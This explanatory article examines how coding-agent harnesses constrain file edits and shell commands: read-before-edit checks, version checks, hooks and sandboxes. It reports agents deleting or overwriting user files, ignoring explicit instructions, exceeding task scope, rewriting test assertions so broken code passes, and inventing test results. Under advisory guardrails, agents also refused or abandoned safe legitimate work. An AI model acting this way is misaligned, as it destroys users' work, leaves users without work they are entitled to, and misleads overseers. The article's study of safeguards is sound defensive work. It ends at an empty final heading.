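# Read-before-edit rules and layered shell guardrails for coding agents

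## How coding agents change files and run commands

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to do software work. The user describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent reads and changes the project's files and runs programs and tests until the task is finished or the user steps in. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the code editor Cursor. These agents commonly run on the user's computer with the user's permissions, so an agent could mistakenly delete any file the user is able to delete.

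Two constraints are meant to limit that kind of damage. One requires the agent to read a file before editing it, and the other applies layers of checks to the commands the agent runs. How much either can prevent depends on how the agent acts on a machine.

### The agent loop

The language model takes in and produces text but has no access to the disk. It works through a second program, the harness, which Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes as the layer around the model that provides its tools and manages the text it receives. When the model's output contains a tool call, a structured request naming a tool and its arguments, the harness can carry it out or refuse it.

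Anthropic illustrates the cycle with a small job, repairing the failing tests for a file called auth.ts:

1. The harness sends the model the user's request, along with standing instructions and a list of tools. The model responds with a tool call to run the project's tests. The harness runs them and returns the output: three failures.
2. The model requests the contents of auth.ts and of its test file, and the harness returns both.
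3. The model requests an edit to auth.ts and then a second test run. The harness makes the change, runs the tests and returns the result, which is now a pass.
4. The model responds in plain text with no tool call, and the loop ends.

Every check described in later sections happens after the model requests a call and before the call runs. If the harness refuses the call, the session continues. The model receives a rejection message in place of the result and, according to Anthropic, typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. A good explanation in that message can lead the model to correct its request, but without one the model can end up doing what was refused in another way.

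*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) presents the loop as an algorithm. The agent's working state, *I*, starts as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the tool descriptions. The harness then adds the user's message. On each pass, the harness shortens *I* if it exceeds the model's input limit, sends it to the model, and receives a response *R* and a possibly empty set *T* of tool calls. It adds *R* to *I*, executes the calls in *T*, and adds their results to *I*. The loop ends when *T* is empty. The paper draws mainly on the public source code of Codex and reports the same core design in Claude Code, OpenCode, Goose and Gemini CLI.

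The model therefore works from a copy of a file's text that entered *I* on an earlier pass. Nothing in the loop itself refreshes that copy when the file on disk changes.

### Built-in file tools and the shell tool

One of the two ways an agent can reach files is through a built-in file tool, which is a read, edit or write operation that the harness itself implements. Claude Code's edit tool, for instance, replaces a specified passage of existing text with new text. Because the harness's own code carries out the operation, the harness has the path and the exact change before the file is modified. It can check whether the path is on a list of forbidden locations and whether the agent has read the file during the session, and refuse the call if either check fails.

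The shell tool runs any command the model writes. A command is a line of text for the operating system's command interpreter, and it can start any program on the machine, such as a compiler, a test suite, a package installer, or a script the model wrote a minute earlier. The harness has the text of the command beforehand and its printed output afterwards, but no record of what the program does in between.

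*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that builds a project containing a malicious dependency (third-party code the project relies on). The agent runs an ordinary build command, so a user who sees it in an approval prompt has no reason to object. During the build, a script in the dependency reads the user's SSH key, a credential for logging in to other machines, and changes the user's shell configuration. A policy on the agent's built-in file tools would not stop this, because the script doesn't use them.

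Claude Code also applies its file rules to some file commands that it recognises in the text of a shell command, and to files that a command redirects its output to. They do not cover files that a script opens itself.

Coding agents need a shell tool, though omitting it would be simpler, because built-in tools cover a fixed set of operations and software work requires compilers and test runners. The shell's share of agent activity appears to be growing. Zhong and colleagues note that some recent work recommends agents with only a shell. Anthropic explains that on macOS and Linux, Claude Code leaves out its two built-in search tools by default, and the model searches through the shell instead. When activity moves to the shell, the harness has a line of text to check instead of a specific operation.

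### What public reports show about the damage

At SOSP 2026, an operating systems conference, Zhong and colleagues presented what they describe as the first systematic study of how agents misuse file access. They collected 290 public reports dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 are issues that users filed on GitHub, and the rest come from social media, product forums, blog posts and the US National Vulnerability Database. The reports concern 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97) and Codex (61). The researchers excluded duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label the full set, and then reviewed its output by hand.

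The reports fall into three categories: 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits in which someone demonstrated a working attack, and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. The impact figures cover the 207 incidents and exploits, except those where the relevant fact is unknown. Overwriting is the most common kind of harm, at 44%. It includes source files replaced with placeholder stubs, files cut to zero bytes, and real data replaced with generated data. Deletion accounts for 39% and leaked secrets, such as passwords and access keys, for 17%. In 42% of cases the harm reached beyond the project folder, to system files, the user's other documents or credentials.

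Forty percent of the cases with a known outcome were beyond recovery: 23% were total losses and 17% partial ones, such as work the user had not yet saved to version control. Another 29% took substantial effort to repair, for example from backups. The remaining 31% were easy to undo.

In reports that record what the agent did after the harm, the agent carried on as though nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account in another 11%, for instance by inventing test results. Users noticed the harm at once in 83% of the cases where their awareness is known, but that figure is surely too high because users who never notice harm don't report it.

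The public reports in this collection show which kinds of failure occur but not how often, because nobody counted the sessions that ended without incident. People are also more likely to report a wiped drive than a mangled comment. Claude Code's 97 reports may reflect its number of users, or their habit of filing issues in public, as much as anything about the product. The 49 exploits mostly reflect where people looked for attacks. The study does establish that agents have destroyed things their users could not get back, in many products and in many ways, and often without an attacker. Zhong and colleagues trace 130 of the 290 reports at least partly to a wrong action by the model, such as deleting files that the user wanted archived, and 21 to hostile instructions hidden in material that the agent had read.

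### Two constraints

The read-before-edit rule prevents a coding agent from changing an existing file it has not read in the current session. The rule is needed because language models can produce a plausible version of a file they have never seen, and writing that version to disk would destroy the real contents. The harness can enforce the rule because it implements both reading and editing, so it can record which files the agent has read. The rule only prevents overwriting through the built-in file tools, and it does not check whether an edit is good. Anthropic has loosened the rule to let newer Claude models edit some files without reading them first.

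Shell commands need different checks because the harness doesn't perform the operation itself and has only the command's text to check. Products therefore apply several checks in a row, called layers. A command filter matches the text against rules that allow the command, deny it or ask the user. A sandbox uses the operating system to limit which files and network hosts the command can reach, whatever its text says. A person can approve the command, or a model called a classifier can judge whether it may go ahead without asking the person. Users can also add hooks, which are their own programs that the harness runs at fixed points. Products don't have to use all of these layers, and many leave some off by default. Any layer can let a harmful action through (a miss) or block an action the user would have wanted (a false refusal).

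### Instructions and enforced rules

Telling an agent not to touch a file is simpler than enforcing a rule. Claude Code reads a project file named CLAUDE.md at the start of each session, and a user can write in it that nobody may edit the production settings. The model receives this instruction as additional text in its input. An enforced rule, by contrast, is code in the harness that runs on each tool call, regardless of what the model has written. According to Anthropic, prompts and CLAUDE.md shape what the model tries to do, while the permission rules, which Claude Code applies itself, determine what it is allowed to do.

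Agents follow instructions much of the time, so a user who has watched one obey for a week will tend to rely on instructions even though they sometimes fail. Among the 290 reports, Zhong and colleagues found 56 in which the model had failed to follow an explicit instruction. In 38 of them it ignored the instruction, and in 28 the instruction had dropped out of its input; some reports show both. One agent, asked for an explanation, wrote that it tends to "skip the step of checking the rules" when absorbed in a problem, but such an explanation is itself generated text and poor evidence of the cause. Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026), in *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*, report from their own experience and that of others that agents obey inconsistently. Often an agent apologises, so the instruction was evidently still available to it, and soon does the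 same thing again.

The 28 cases of lost instructions have a different cause. A long session exceeds the model's context window, which is the maximum length of input it accepts. The harness then compacts the session, typically by having a model summarise it and continuing from the summary. The full transcript may survive in storage, but as Tirmazi and colleagues point out, the agent no longer works from it, and the next compaction starts from the previous summary. An instruction that a summary omits is lost for the rest of the session unless someone repeats it. A better model does not help at that point, because the instruction is no longer in its input.

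Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly rules disappear from agents' summaries in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. They had agents rebuild existing programs from scratch under three rules: no copying of the original, no internet access, and an original implementation. A judging model then checked which rules each summary still contained. On average, about one of the three was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth, with large differences between models. The experiment used only two programs, and an agent may still follow a rule that is missing from its summary.

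In real sessions between users and agents, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times more often than descriptions of what to build. Salle and colleagues offer a persuasive explanation. An agent can recover its progress by reading the files it has written, whereas a prohibition exists only in the conversation. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives the example of an agent told to suggest emails for deletion and wait for approval. The agent waits at first, but when the user tells it to continue after compaction, it deletes ten of the emails.

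Claude Code includes the contents of CLAUDE.md in the model's input with every request, and Anthropic advises users to keep lasting rules there rather than in conversation. This addresses forgetting, but not the 38 reports in which the model had the instruction and ignored it. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* states that the file is context, not enforced configuration.

### How far better instructions can go

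The instructions in those reports may have been vague, too numerous, or irrelevant to the moment. *AGENTGUARD* (Dai and Wang, 2027) tested what carefully written instructions can achieve. The study distilled 461 recorded failures of coding agents into 15 written guardrails. Each names a situation, the action to avoid, any exception, and what to do instead. For example, one guardrail requires an agent fixing a bug to repair the program rather than change the failing test so that it passes, unless the task is to correct the test. To keep the text short, the agent loads only the guardrails relevant to its current kind of work.

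The trial used 100 other tasks, each with a planted problem such as an unsafe request, a missing file or an ambiguous instruction. Claude Code, running the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted every task three times with the guardrails and three times without, for 300 runs each way. Three people reviewed all 600 runs.

| Share of 300 runs | Without guardrails | With guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| At least one abnormal action | 69.0% | 26.7% |
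| Planted problem handled correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
| All legitimate work completed | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Legitimate work refused or abandoned | 0% | 19.3% |
| Whole task successful | 21.7% | 35.0% |

These guardrails are advisory. Dai and Wang state that they add text to the model's input and neither change permissions nor intercept any action. For mere text the effect is large, and it cost almost nothing, with a rise of 2.5% in the average price of a run. The reviewers could see which runs had the guardrails, which may have flattered them somewhat, but a fall from 207 abnormal runs to 80 is hard to put down to that alone. (Since every task contained a trap, neither number is a rate for everyday work.)

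Still, more than a quarter of the runs with guardrails went wrong, and in 33 of the 100 tasks abnormal behaviour appeared both with and without them. In 58 runs with the guardrails, the agent also refused or abandoned legitimate work that was safe and possible, although nothing had blocked it. It never did this without the guardrails. Completed legitimate work fell from 49% to 42%, but that drop could be due to chance. Good instructions are therefore well worth having where an occasional failure is tolerable, but they fail too often to protect a file that must not change.

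### How a hook blocks a call

A hook lets a script, rather than the model, decide whether to block a command. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* gives an example in which the user has registered a script to run before any shell command that deletes files. The model issues a command to delete a temporary build folder. The harness first checks that the call is for the shell tool and that the command is a deletion, then starts the script and passes it the tool's name and the full command as structured data. The script detects a forced deletion, which it was written to block, and returns the verdict "deny" with a reason. The harness cancels the call and passes the reason to the model. If the script had returned no verdict, the harness would not have treated that as approval, and the command would have gone on to the ordinary permission checks.

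A simpler script can use its exit code, the number a program returns when it ends, instead of a structured verdict. According to Anthropic, a code of 0 means no objection, and 2 blocks the call and sends the script's error message to the model. With most other codes and no valid verdict, the action goes ahead, so a protective script that crashes doesn't stop the action unless the user has configured the hook to block on failure.

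*YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) measures how a hook affects the package versions that coding agents declare. Agents often add third-party packages in outdated versions that they reproduce from training data. The YUL hook looks up each package in the official registry before the declaration is written to disk, blocks it if a newer release exists, and returns the correct version number. Without the hook, Claude Opus 5.5 declared an outdated version in 42 of 146 runs. With it, the model tried to do so about as often, in 42 of 144 runs, but 39 of those 42 runs ended on the latest release after the agent read the hook's message and tried again.

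YUL's check is easy to automate, though, because a program can look up whether a version is the latest and, if it isn't, which version is. No registry records whether a user would want a given folder deleted. A hook can only apply a test that its author could write down in advance, and it runs only on the calls it is set to match. Anthropic's example of a hook for protected files covers the edit and write tools, so it doesn't run if the model changes one of those files through a shell command. To detect such changes, Anthropic advises either matching the shell tools as well and having the script list the changed files, or scanning the whole project once at the end of each turn, which finds changes only after they have happened.

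## The read-before-edit rule, check by check

The harness can easily record which files an agent has read, but that record alone does not make an edit safe. A full version of the rule also checks that the file has not changed since the agent read it, and that the passage the model quotes as its target appears exactly once in the file.

### The rule as an algorithm

The harness keeps a table, *R*, for each session. When the agent reads the file at path *p*, the harness stores a pair (*v*, *c*) under *p*. The value *v* identifies the file's version. It can be a timestamp, the last modification time the operating system records for the file, or a content hash, a short code computed from the file's bytes that in practice changes whenever the bytes do. The value *c* is true if the model received the whole file and false if it received only part.

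An edit call contains a path *p*, the old text and the new text. The harness then takes four steps:

1. It looks up *p* in *R*. If there is no entry, or if *c* is false, it refuses the edit and asks for a full read.
2. It determines the file's current version and compares it with *v*. If they differ, the agent is working from a stale read, and the harness refuses the edit and asks for another read.
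3. It counts how often the old text occurs in the current file. If the count is zero, it refuses the edit. If the count is above one, it refuses unless the call explicitly asks to replace every occurrence.
4. It replaces the text, writes the file, and stores the new version in *R* with *c* set to true.

The update in step 4 keeps the agent's own edit from looking like an outside change. Without it, the agent would have to reread the file after every edit.

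When the agent overwrites a whole file, the call contains only the new content, so step 3 has nothing to count and only the lookup and the version comparison protect the file. A complete read matters most here, because a model that has received only 2,000 lines of a 3,000-line file is likely to destroy the last 1,000 when it writes the file back. When the file is new, there is nothing to read, so the harness only has to check that nothing exists at the path yet.

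### A worked example

Suppose a project has this configuration file, and the user wants the web server moved to port 9090:

```
[web]
port = 8080
timeout = 30

[database]
port = 5432
timeout = 30
```

The table compares two forms of the rule. The strict version check follows the four steps exactly. The check against current content also requires an earlier read, but if the version has changed, it counts matches instead of refusing the edit. Anthropic documents this more lenient form for Claude Code's Edit tool.

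| Situation | Requested edit | Strict version check | Check against current content |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has never read the file | `port = 80` to `port = 9090` | Refuse: no read | Refuse: no read |
| The agent has read the file, and nothing has changed | `port = 8080` to `port = 9090` | Apply | Apply |
| After the read, the user set the database timeout to 60 | `port = 8080` to `port = 9090` | Refuse: stale read | Apply |
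| After the read, the user set the web port to 8000 | `port = 8080` to `port = 9090` | Refuse: stale read | Refuse: no match |
| The agent has read the file, and nothing has changed | `timeout = 30` to `timeout = 90` | Refuse: two matches | Refuse: two matches |
| After the read, the user set the web timeout to 45 | `timeout = 30` to `timeout = 90` | Refuse: stale read | Apply, to the database timeout |

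In the unread case, the model has guessed 80, the usual port for a web server. The text `port = 80` occurs exactly once in the file, as the first nine characters of `port = 8080`. Without the read requirement, the edit would go through and leave the line `port = 909080`, which is not a valid port. An exact match therefore doesn't guarantee that the model knows what the file contains, although Claude Code now accepts a match without a read from newer models in many cases.

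When the user has made the unrelated change to the database timeout, the lenient form lets the agent edit the file without rereading it. The harness replaces only the quoted text in the current file, so the user's new timeout survives. According to Anthropic, the call's result also includes a note that the file contains other changes, so that the model rereads it before any edit that depends on the surrounding text. The strict check would require one more round before the agent made the same edit.

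When the target text appears twice, the model can extend the quotation upwards to include `port = 8080`, which makes it unique, or replace both occurrences.

In the last row, the model meant to change the web timeout but quoted too little. The uniqueness test would have stopped the edit on an unchanged file, but the user's change removed one of the two matches, and the remaining match, now unique, is in the wrong section. Anthropic says that matching against the current content keeps such edits safe. It does prevent the edit from silently undoing the user's change, but it doesn't guarantee that the harness changes the passage the model intended. This failure is probably rare because it requires both a careless quotation and an outside change to one of the matching lines, though repeated lines are common in configuration files and tests.

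### Lost updates

The version check prevents what database engineers call a lost update, a problem much older than coding agents. Two people open the same record, each changes something, and each saves the whole record. The later save erases the earlier change without warning.

One remedy is a lock, which keeps others from writing until the first writer has finished. Locks suit coding agents badly because users could not save their own files while the model composes a response or waits for approval. Kung and Robinson (1981), in *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control*, proposed doing without locks where conflicts are rare. In their scheme, a transaction (a group of reads and writes that belong together) reads what it needs and makes its changes on private copies, and the system then validates it. Let *RS*(*T*) be everything that transaction *T* has read and *WS*(*U*) everything that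 another transaction *U* has written. In the simplest form of the scheme, *T* may write its changes only if *RS*(*T*) ∩ *WS*(*U*) is empty for every *U* that finished after *T* began. Otherwise, *T* starts again.

A coding agent under the strict check goes through the same phases. It reads a file, composes an edit, and either writes it or starts again with a new read. But Kung and Robinson's test covers everything the transaction has read, while the read-before-edit rule checks only the file about to change. If an agent reads the port number in the configuration file and copies it into a deployment script, the edit passes even if the user has changed the port in the meantime, because the script is unchanged. The lenient form narrows the check further, from the whole file to the quoted passage.

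In the same simple form of the scheme, validation and writing also happen inside a critical section, a stretch of code that only one transaction can execute at a time, so nothing can change between the two steps. A user's text editor doesn't coordinate with the harness this way, so it can change a file after the harness checks it but before the harness writes to it.

The web has a closely related rule. Under *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), a server can send a version label, called an entity tag, with a document. A program that wants to update the document returns the label with its request, and the server rejects the update with code 412 if the label is out of date. *Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012) introduced code 428, which a server can use to reject any update sent without a version label. The 412 response corresponds to refusing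 an edit based on a stale read, and the 428 response to refusing an edit to a file that was never read.

On the web, the program that sends the update has to store the label and return it. In a coding agent, the harness does this for the model, so the model can't pass the check just by claiming to have read a file.

### The rule in three harnesses

Implementations differ in what they count as a read and in how they detect a change. Anthropic documents the behaviour of Claude Code's tools. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a small harness for the experiments in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* and published its tool descriptions. Charmbracelet's open-source agent, Crush, has its edit check in *edit.go* and its read tool in *view.go*.

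| | Claude Code's Edit tool | Harness of Fan and colleagues | Crush's edit tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read that returned only part of the file | Does not count if the harness cut it short | Does not count | Counts |
| File changed since the read | Apply if the old text still matches exactly once | Refuse, based on a content hash | Refuse, based on the modification time |
| Comparison of the old text | Exact, including whitespace | Byte for byte, including line endings | Exact, after converting line endings to one style |

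**Partial reads.** Fan and colleagues' harness counts a read as complete only if it starts at the first line and covers the entire file in one call. By default, a call returns up to 2,000 lines. An agent that reads a 3,000-line file in two calls still may not edit it, even though it has received every line. Above a configurable size limit, the read tool returns an error that suggests the shell instead, so the agent can never satisfy the rule for such a file. The requirement therefore pushes work on the largest files into the shell, where the rule does not apply.

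Claude Code similarly limits each read to 25,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) by default. If the model asks for a longer file, it receives the first page and a notice that the view is partial, and that read does not satisfy the rule. In recent versions, the model can get around the limit by requesting the whole file in one call, if the file fits in the remaining context window.

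Charmbracelet's Crush does not record whether the model has viewed a whole file. It counts every successful view of a text file as a read, even a view of ten lines. This leniency matters less for small replacements, because the model must still quote the old text exactly and would have to guess correctly any passage it had not received.

**Reads through the shell.** Claude Code also counts some shell commands as reads, including common programs for printing and searching files. The command must work on a single file, print at least some of its text, and not pass the output to another program or file. A search that prints one matching line therefore satisfies the rule, even though a first page of 25,000 tokens does not. Shell reads probably count because the model often searches through the shell, and Claude Code would otherwise refuse the first attempt at many edits.

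Fan and colleagues' harness ignores reads through the shell. It also does not track which files shell commands change, so an agent that has modified a file through the shell must read it again before using the edit tool. This is safer because the command's effect on the text is uncertain until the agent rereads the file.

**Timestamps and hashes.** A content hash detects any change to the file and stays the same if a program saves identical text again. A timestamp check would refuse the edit after such a save. Timestamps can also miss real changes. Crush stores the time of the agent's last read and refuses an edit if the file's modification time, cut to the whole second, is later. This check misses a change made in the same second as the read. It also misses an older copy restored with its original date, because that date is before the read. In both cases, the only remaining protection is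 that the edit's old text must match the file.

Claude Code may once have had a strict version check. An unofficial reconstruction of its code by Southbridge Research includes a test that refused an edit if the file's modification time was earlier or later than the recorded one. This test would also have caught the restored copy. If the reconstruction is right, Anthropic has since given up some protection to get fewer refusals.

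**The gap before the write.** Crush leaves a wide gap between checking a file and writing to it. In the code as of June 2026, the edit tool compares the times, reads the current text, prepares the complete new content of the file, and asks the user for permission. Once the user agrees, it writes the prepared content without checking the file again. Suppose the user notices a typo while the prompt is open, corrects it in a text editor, and then approves the agent's edit. The write restores the typo. The correction is also missing from Crush's history of file versions, which stores the text from before the prompt. The version check is meant to prevent this kind of lost update, but it can happen for as long as the prompt stays open. Repeating that check after approval would close most of the gap.

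**Forbidden and unreadable files.** Claude Code's Edit and Write tools refuse to change or create a file at any path the user has forbidden the agent to read. Anthropic's reason is that the model must be able to read back what it changes. The tools also refuse files in many older text encodings, and the error message suggests either using a shell command that preserves the encoding or asking the user about converting the file.

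None of this shows how much damage the rule prevents. Fan and colleagues ran 176 experimental settings but kept the read check the same wherever the file tools were available. In some settings, they removed those tools and left only the shell. This also removed the read check, the automatic error reports after each edit, and the tool instructions, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one of them. Models with good command of the shell worked effectively without file tools and at substantially lower cost. This gives developers who want cheaper agents a reason to choose a shell-only design, which has no read check.

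### Line numbers and patches

Before exact quotation became common, some agents located their edits by line number. SWE-agent, which Yang, Jimenez and colleagues presented in *SWE-agent: Agent-Computer Interfaces Enable Automated Software Engineering* (2024), had the model open a file in a viewer that displayed up to 100 lines at a time and then replace a numbered range of lines. Line numbers easily become outdated, because any edit that adds or removes a line renumbers all the lines below it.

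SWE-agent's main safeguard ran after each edit. It used a linter, a program that detects errors such as a missing bracket. If the edit had introduced an error, SWE-agent discarded the edit and returned the error to the model. With GPT-4 Turbo, the agent solved 18% of 300 test problems with this check and 15% without it, though the nine-problem difference could be partly luck. A linter cannot detect that a well-formed edit has erased the user's work, so it complements a read check but cannot replace one. The harness of Fan and colleagues uses both, but its linter reports errors in Python files without discarding the edit.

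OpenAI's Codex edits files with patches. A patch lists the lines to remove, the lines to add, and usually some unchanged lines around them that show where the edit belongs. OpenAI's *Apply Patch*, the documentation for developers who build the tool into their own harnesses, states no requirement that the model read the file first. It advises developers to supply the file's contents or a tool for reading them, and to return an error when a patch does not fit.

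Codex relies on an instruction to get the model to read first: the recommended prompt in OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* includes "read enough context before changing a file". The prompt also instructs the model to stop and ask the user if it notices unexpected changes, which doesn't help when the model misses a change.

Codex enforces the match between a patch's quoted context and the file. *The V4A Diff Format* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how Codex reads the current file when it applies a patch and finds the position from the quoted context, without line numbers. This works much like the check against current content. A patch for the web port still applies if the user has changed the database timeout in the example file, but it fails if the user has changed the web port itself. Patches also handle the wrong guess better than exact string replacement does, because they match whole lines,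 so `port = 80` does not match `port = 8080`.

Patches are weaker where text repeats. According to a comment in Codex's *seek sequence* code, the search begins at a given point and first tries to match the quoted lines exactly, then ignores spaces at the ends of lines, and finally ignores spaces at the beginnings too. It returns one position, and the comment doesn't mention checking for a second match. A patch that quotes only `timeout = 30` would then presumably change the web timeout, even if the database timeout was the intended target. Ignoring leading spaces is also risky in Python, where indentation determines which block a line belongs to.

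The format does let the model specify precisely where a change goes. The tool's instructions, reproduced in the forum post *Responses API Patches function*, call for a marker that names the surrounding function or class, plus one to three unchanged lines above and below the change. Those lines are optional, so whether a patch is unambiguous depends on how carefully the model writes it. Claude Code and Crush, by contrast, reject ambiguous edits. Crush's instructions to the model, in *edit.md*, also call for three to five lines of context, but if the model ignores them, the uniqueness test still stops an ambiguous edit.

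Deletion is the clearest gap. In OpenAI's tool, a delete request contains only the file's path, with no quoted text to compare with the file, so nothing shows that the model has ever received the file's contents. OpenAI recommends that developers restrict the permitted folders and consider making backups.

Whoever writes the harness makes this choice, not the maker of the model. Anthropic also offers a text editor tool to developers who build their own agents. The tool's 2025 documentation requires the old text to match exactly, but it states no requirement to read the file first and leaves developers to ensure that the text occurs only once.

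### Other rules about order

The read-before-edit rule is one of many rules that permit one action only after another. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a general tool for enforcing such rules. FORGE records an agent's messages, tool calls and results as a graph that shows which events may have influenced which. It checks each tool call against the user's policy before the call runs, and blocks any that the policy forbids.

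One of their policies prevents a coding agent in the VS Code editor from pushing code to a shared repository until security scanners have passed every edit. If *a* ≺ *b* means "*a* came before *b* and may have influenced it", the policy denies a push when there is an edit *e* for which no passing scan *s* satisfies *e* ≺ *s* ≺ push. An agent that edits code after a scan therefore needs another passing scan before it can push.

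Palumbo and colleagues describe a session in which the agent adds a search function to a small web service. The function inserts the user's input directly into a database query, a well-known security hole. The agent's tests pass, and it tries to push. FORGE blocks the push because the agent has not run a scan since the edit, and returns that reason. The agent runs the scanner, finds the hole, fixes the code, scans again and pushes successfully. The session shows how the mechanism works but does not measure how reliable it is.

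The scan rule concerns the quality of what the agent has written and requires a pass, while the read-before-edit rule requires only that the model has received the text it is about to replace. Both treat an earlier check as out of date once the file has changed, but they detect the change differently. FORGE's policy relies on a record of the agent's edits, and FORGE notes that anyone moving the policy to another agent must list all the tools there that can edit or push. A version check compares the file on disk, so it also detects changes made by the user or by a program that nobody listed.

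A more similar rule appears in FORGE's tests on customer service for an online shop, where an agent must look up an order before changing it. As published, the rule checks only whether a lookup has taken place and does not compare versions. The tests also give some indication of how often capable models act without checking first. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the shop's rules in their instructions in every trial. Across 1,368 retail trials, FORGE still refused 153 tool calls, 29 of them because the agent had not verified product availability.

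## What a prior read does and does not guarantee

The calls refused in FORGE's shop tests show that capable models sometimes act before they have looked. That does not prove that making them look prevents damage. For the read-before-edit rule, the case that it does rests on five premises:

1. Agents do some of their damage because they don't know what a file contains.
2. A read puts the file's text in the model's input, and the text is still there when the model composes the edit.
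3. The model takes that text into account.
4. The file stays the same from the harness's check until the write.
5. The agent makes its changes through the tools that carry the check.

The read-before-edit rule is useful only if editing a file without knowing what it contains causes damage. If any of the other premises is false, an agent can read the file first and the read may still not help.

### Damage from not knowing a file

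Nobody has counted how many of the 290 public reports involve damage by an agent that didn't know what it was replacing. Zhong and colleagues divide the model's wrong actions into wrong goals, wrong scope and incorrect use of tools, with no category for this.

Their figures do put an upper limit on how much of the reported harm the rule could prevent. It addresses only overwriting, which accounts for 44% of the harmful cases, and it would probably prevent considerably fewer than that, because a model can also overwrite a file badly after reading it. A source file full of placeholder stubs could come from a model that never read the original, or equally from one that read it and then abbreviated it.

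Individual reports are hard to classify too. While installing an add-on server, one agent corrupted and then deleted the user's settings file, and the user lost every server configuration and access token in it. Reading the file first would have shown the model that it held tokens, but would not have kept the model from writing it back with an error. The read-before-edit rule does not apply to the deletion.

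Even so, the premise is almost certainly true. The guessed port number in the earlier configuration example shows how such damage happens, though how much of it occurs is unknown.

### Whether the text is still in the model's input

The harness checks its table, *R*, for an entry recording a read of the file. But the edit depends on the model's working state, *I*, which must contain the file's text when the model composes the change. *R* can contain an entry even when the text is missing from *I*.

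A model may not have received the whole file even after a prior read. The harness that Fan and colleagues built requires a complete read before an edit, but it also cuts tool results to 24,000 characters, and their paper mentions no exception for file reads. If there is none, a 1,000-line file with 40 characters per line would count as fully read although the model had received about 60% of it.

Claude Code's documented policy allows this mismatch, because it counts some partial views through the shell as reads. Since the first week of June 2026, a search within a single file has also counted (Anthropic, 2026). The Write tool, which replaces whole files, accepts the same views as the Edit tool. An older model that must always read first can therefore replace a 3,000-line file after a search that printed one line of it.

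A harness can also remove a file's text from the context after the model has read it. When a session in Fan and colleagues' harness reaches 60% of the usable context window, the harness replaces long tool outputs from earlier turns with a short stub that gives their size. At 85%, it has a model summarise the oldest part of the session. The summary is supposed to list the paths examined and the key changes made, and its prompt asks for no transcription. The model may then have a note that it examined a file but none of the file's text. The recorded read remains valid for the rest of the session, and the published tool descriptions include no rule that cancels it when the text is removed.

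With a stub, the model can at least see that something is missing. In 64 settings, the harness also offered a tool for retrieving the removed output, but no model used it in 36 of them. The models may have reread the files instead, another option given in the stub.

Since October 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude Code has by default compacted conversations of more than 200,000 tokens that have been idle for about 54 minutes, so a user can return from a break to a model that no longer has the files it read earlier. Until 3 November, a model that reread an unchanged file could receive a notice that nothing had changed instead of the file's content. The notice saved tokens when the first copy was still in the input, but it didn't help a model that had lost that copy. A second read now returns the content.

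Subagents raise the same problem. A subagent is a separate model session that the main agent starts for part of a job. In Claude Code, it normally has its own context window and returns only its final result to the main agent. If a subagent reads a file and reports on it, the main agent has only a description of the file. A harness that kept one table of read files for both would let the main agent overwrite text it had never received.

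A harness could close most of this gap by removing a file's entry from *R* whenever it removes the file's text from *I*. The model would then have to reread the file after compaction, which uses tokens when they are scarce. For small edits, exact matching gives much of the same protection without a reread, because a model that has lost the text will usually fail to quote it. Overwriting a file requires no quotation, so exact matching can't catch the loss in that case.

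### Whether the model acts on what it has read

In 76 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the model pursued the wrong goal, and in 50 it went beyond the scope of its task (a report can fall under both). Some agents deleted files the user had asked them to rename. Others changed a test's assertions so that a broken program would pass. An agent that rewrites assertions this way has very likely read the test, and a careful read makes the change more effective.

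Reading a file first also does little to prevent scope errors. One user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and the agent deleted all of the project's code. The agent needed to know which files it had created, and a file's text seldom shows that.

The study doesn't report whether these agents had read the files first, so its numbers don't measure how often the read-before-edit rule fails. They do show that a good deal of harm has causes that reading a file first doesn't address.

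The model sometimes learns from a read that it should not edit the file. The file may begin with a warning that a program generates it and that nobody should edit it by hand. Anthropic also notes that when the model views a file through the shell, Claude Code loads any project instructions that apply to that file or its folder. Those instructions may include one against editing the file. The model can still ignore such a warning or instruction, as it can any other.

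### Changes between the check and the write

Crush can overwrite a user's correction because it does not check the file again after the user approves an edit. *Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files*, a blog post about Claude Code's source code, describes a design that avoids this by checking the file twice. The first check runs before the approval prompt, so the user doesn't review an edit that is bound to fail. The second runs after approval and compares the file's modification time and content.

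The code contains no asynchronous operation between this later check and the write, so the program cannot pause there and turn to other work. In a code comment, developers are asked to keep it that way. When two agents run in the same process, neither can therefore write between the other's check and its write.

Other programs, such as the user's text editor or a second copy of the harness, can still save the file in that instant. A second copy is realistic because Claude Code can run the members of an agent team as separate processes. Ordinary file systems have no operation that writes a file only if it is unchanged, so some gap will remain.

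That gap is tiny, though, compared with the minutes a prompt can stay open. If the harness checks again just before writing, the file will almost always be unchanged since that check. If it checks only before the prompt, any edit the user makes to the file while deciding will go undetected.

### The shell as a way around file rules

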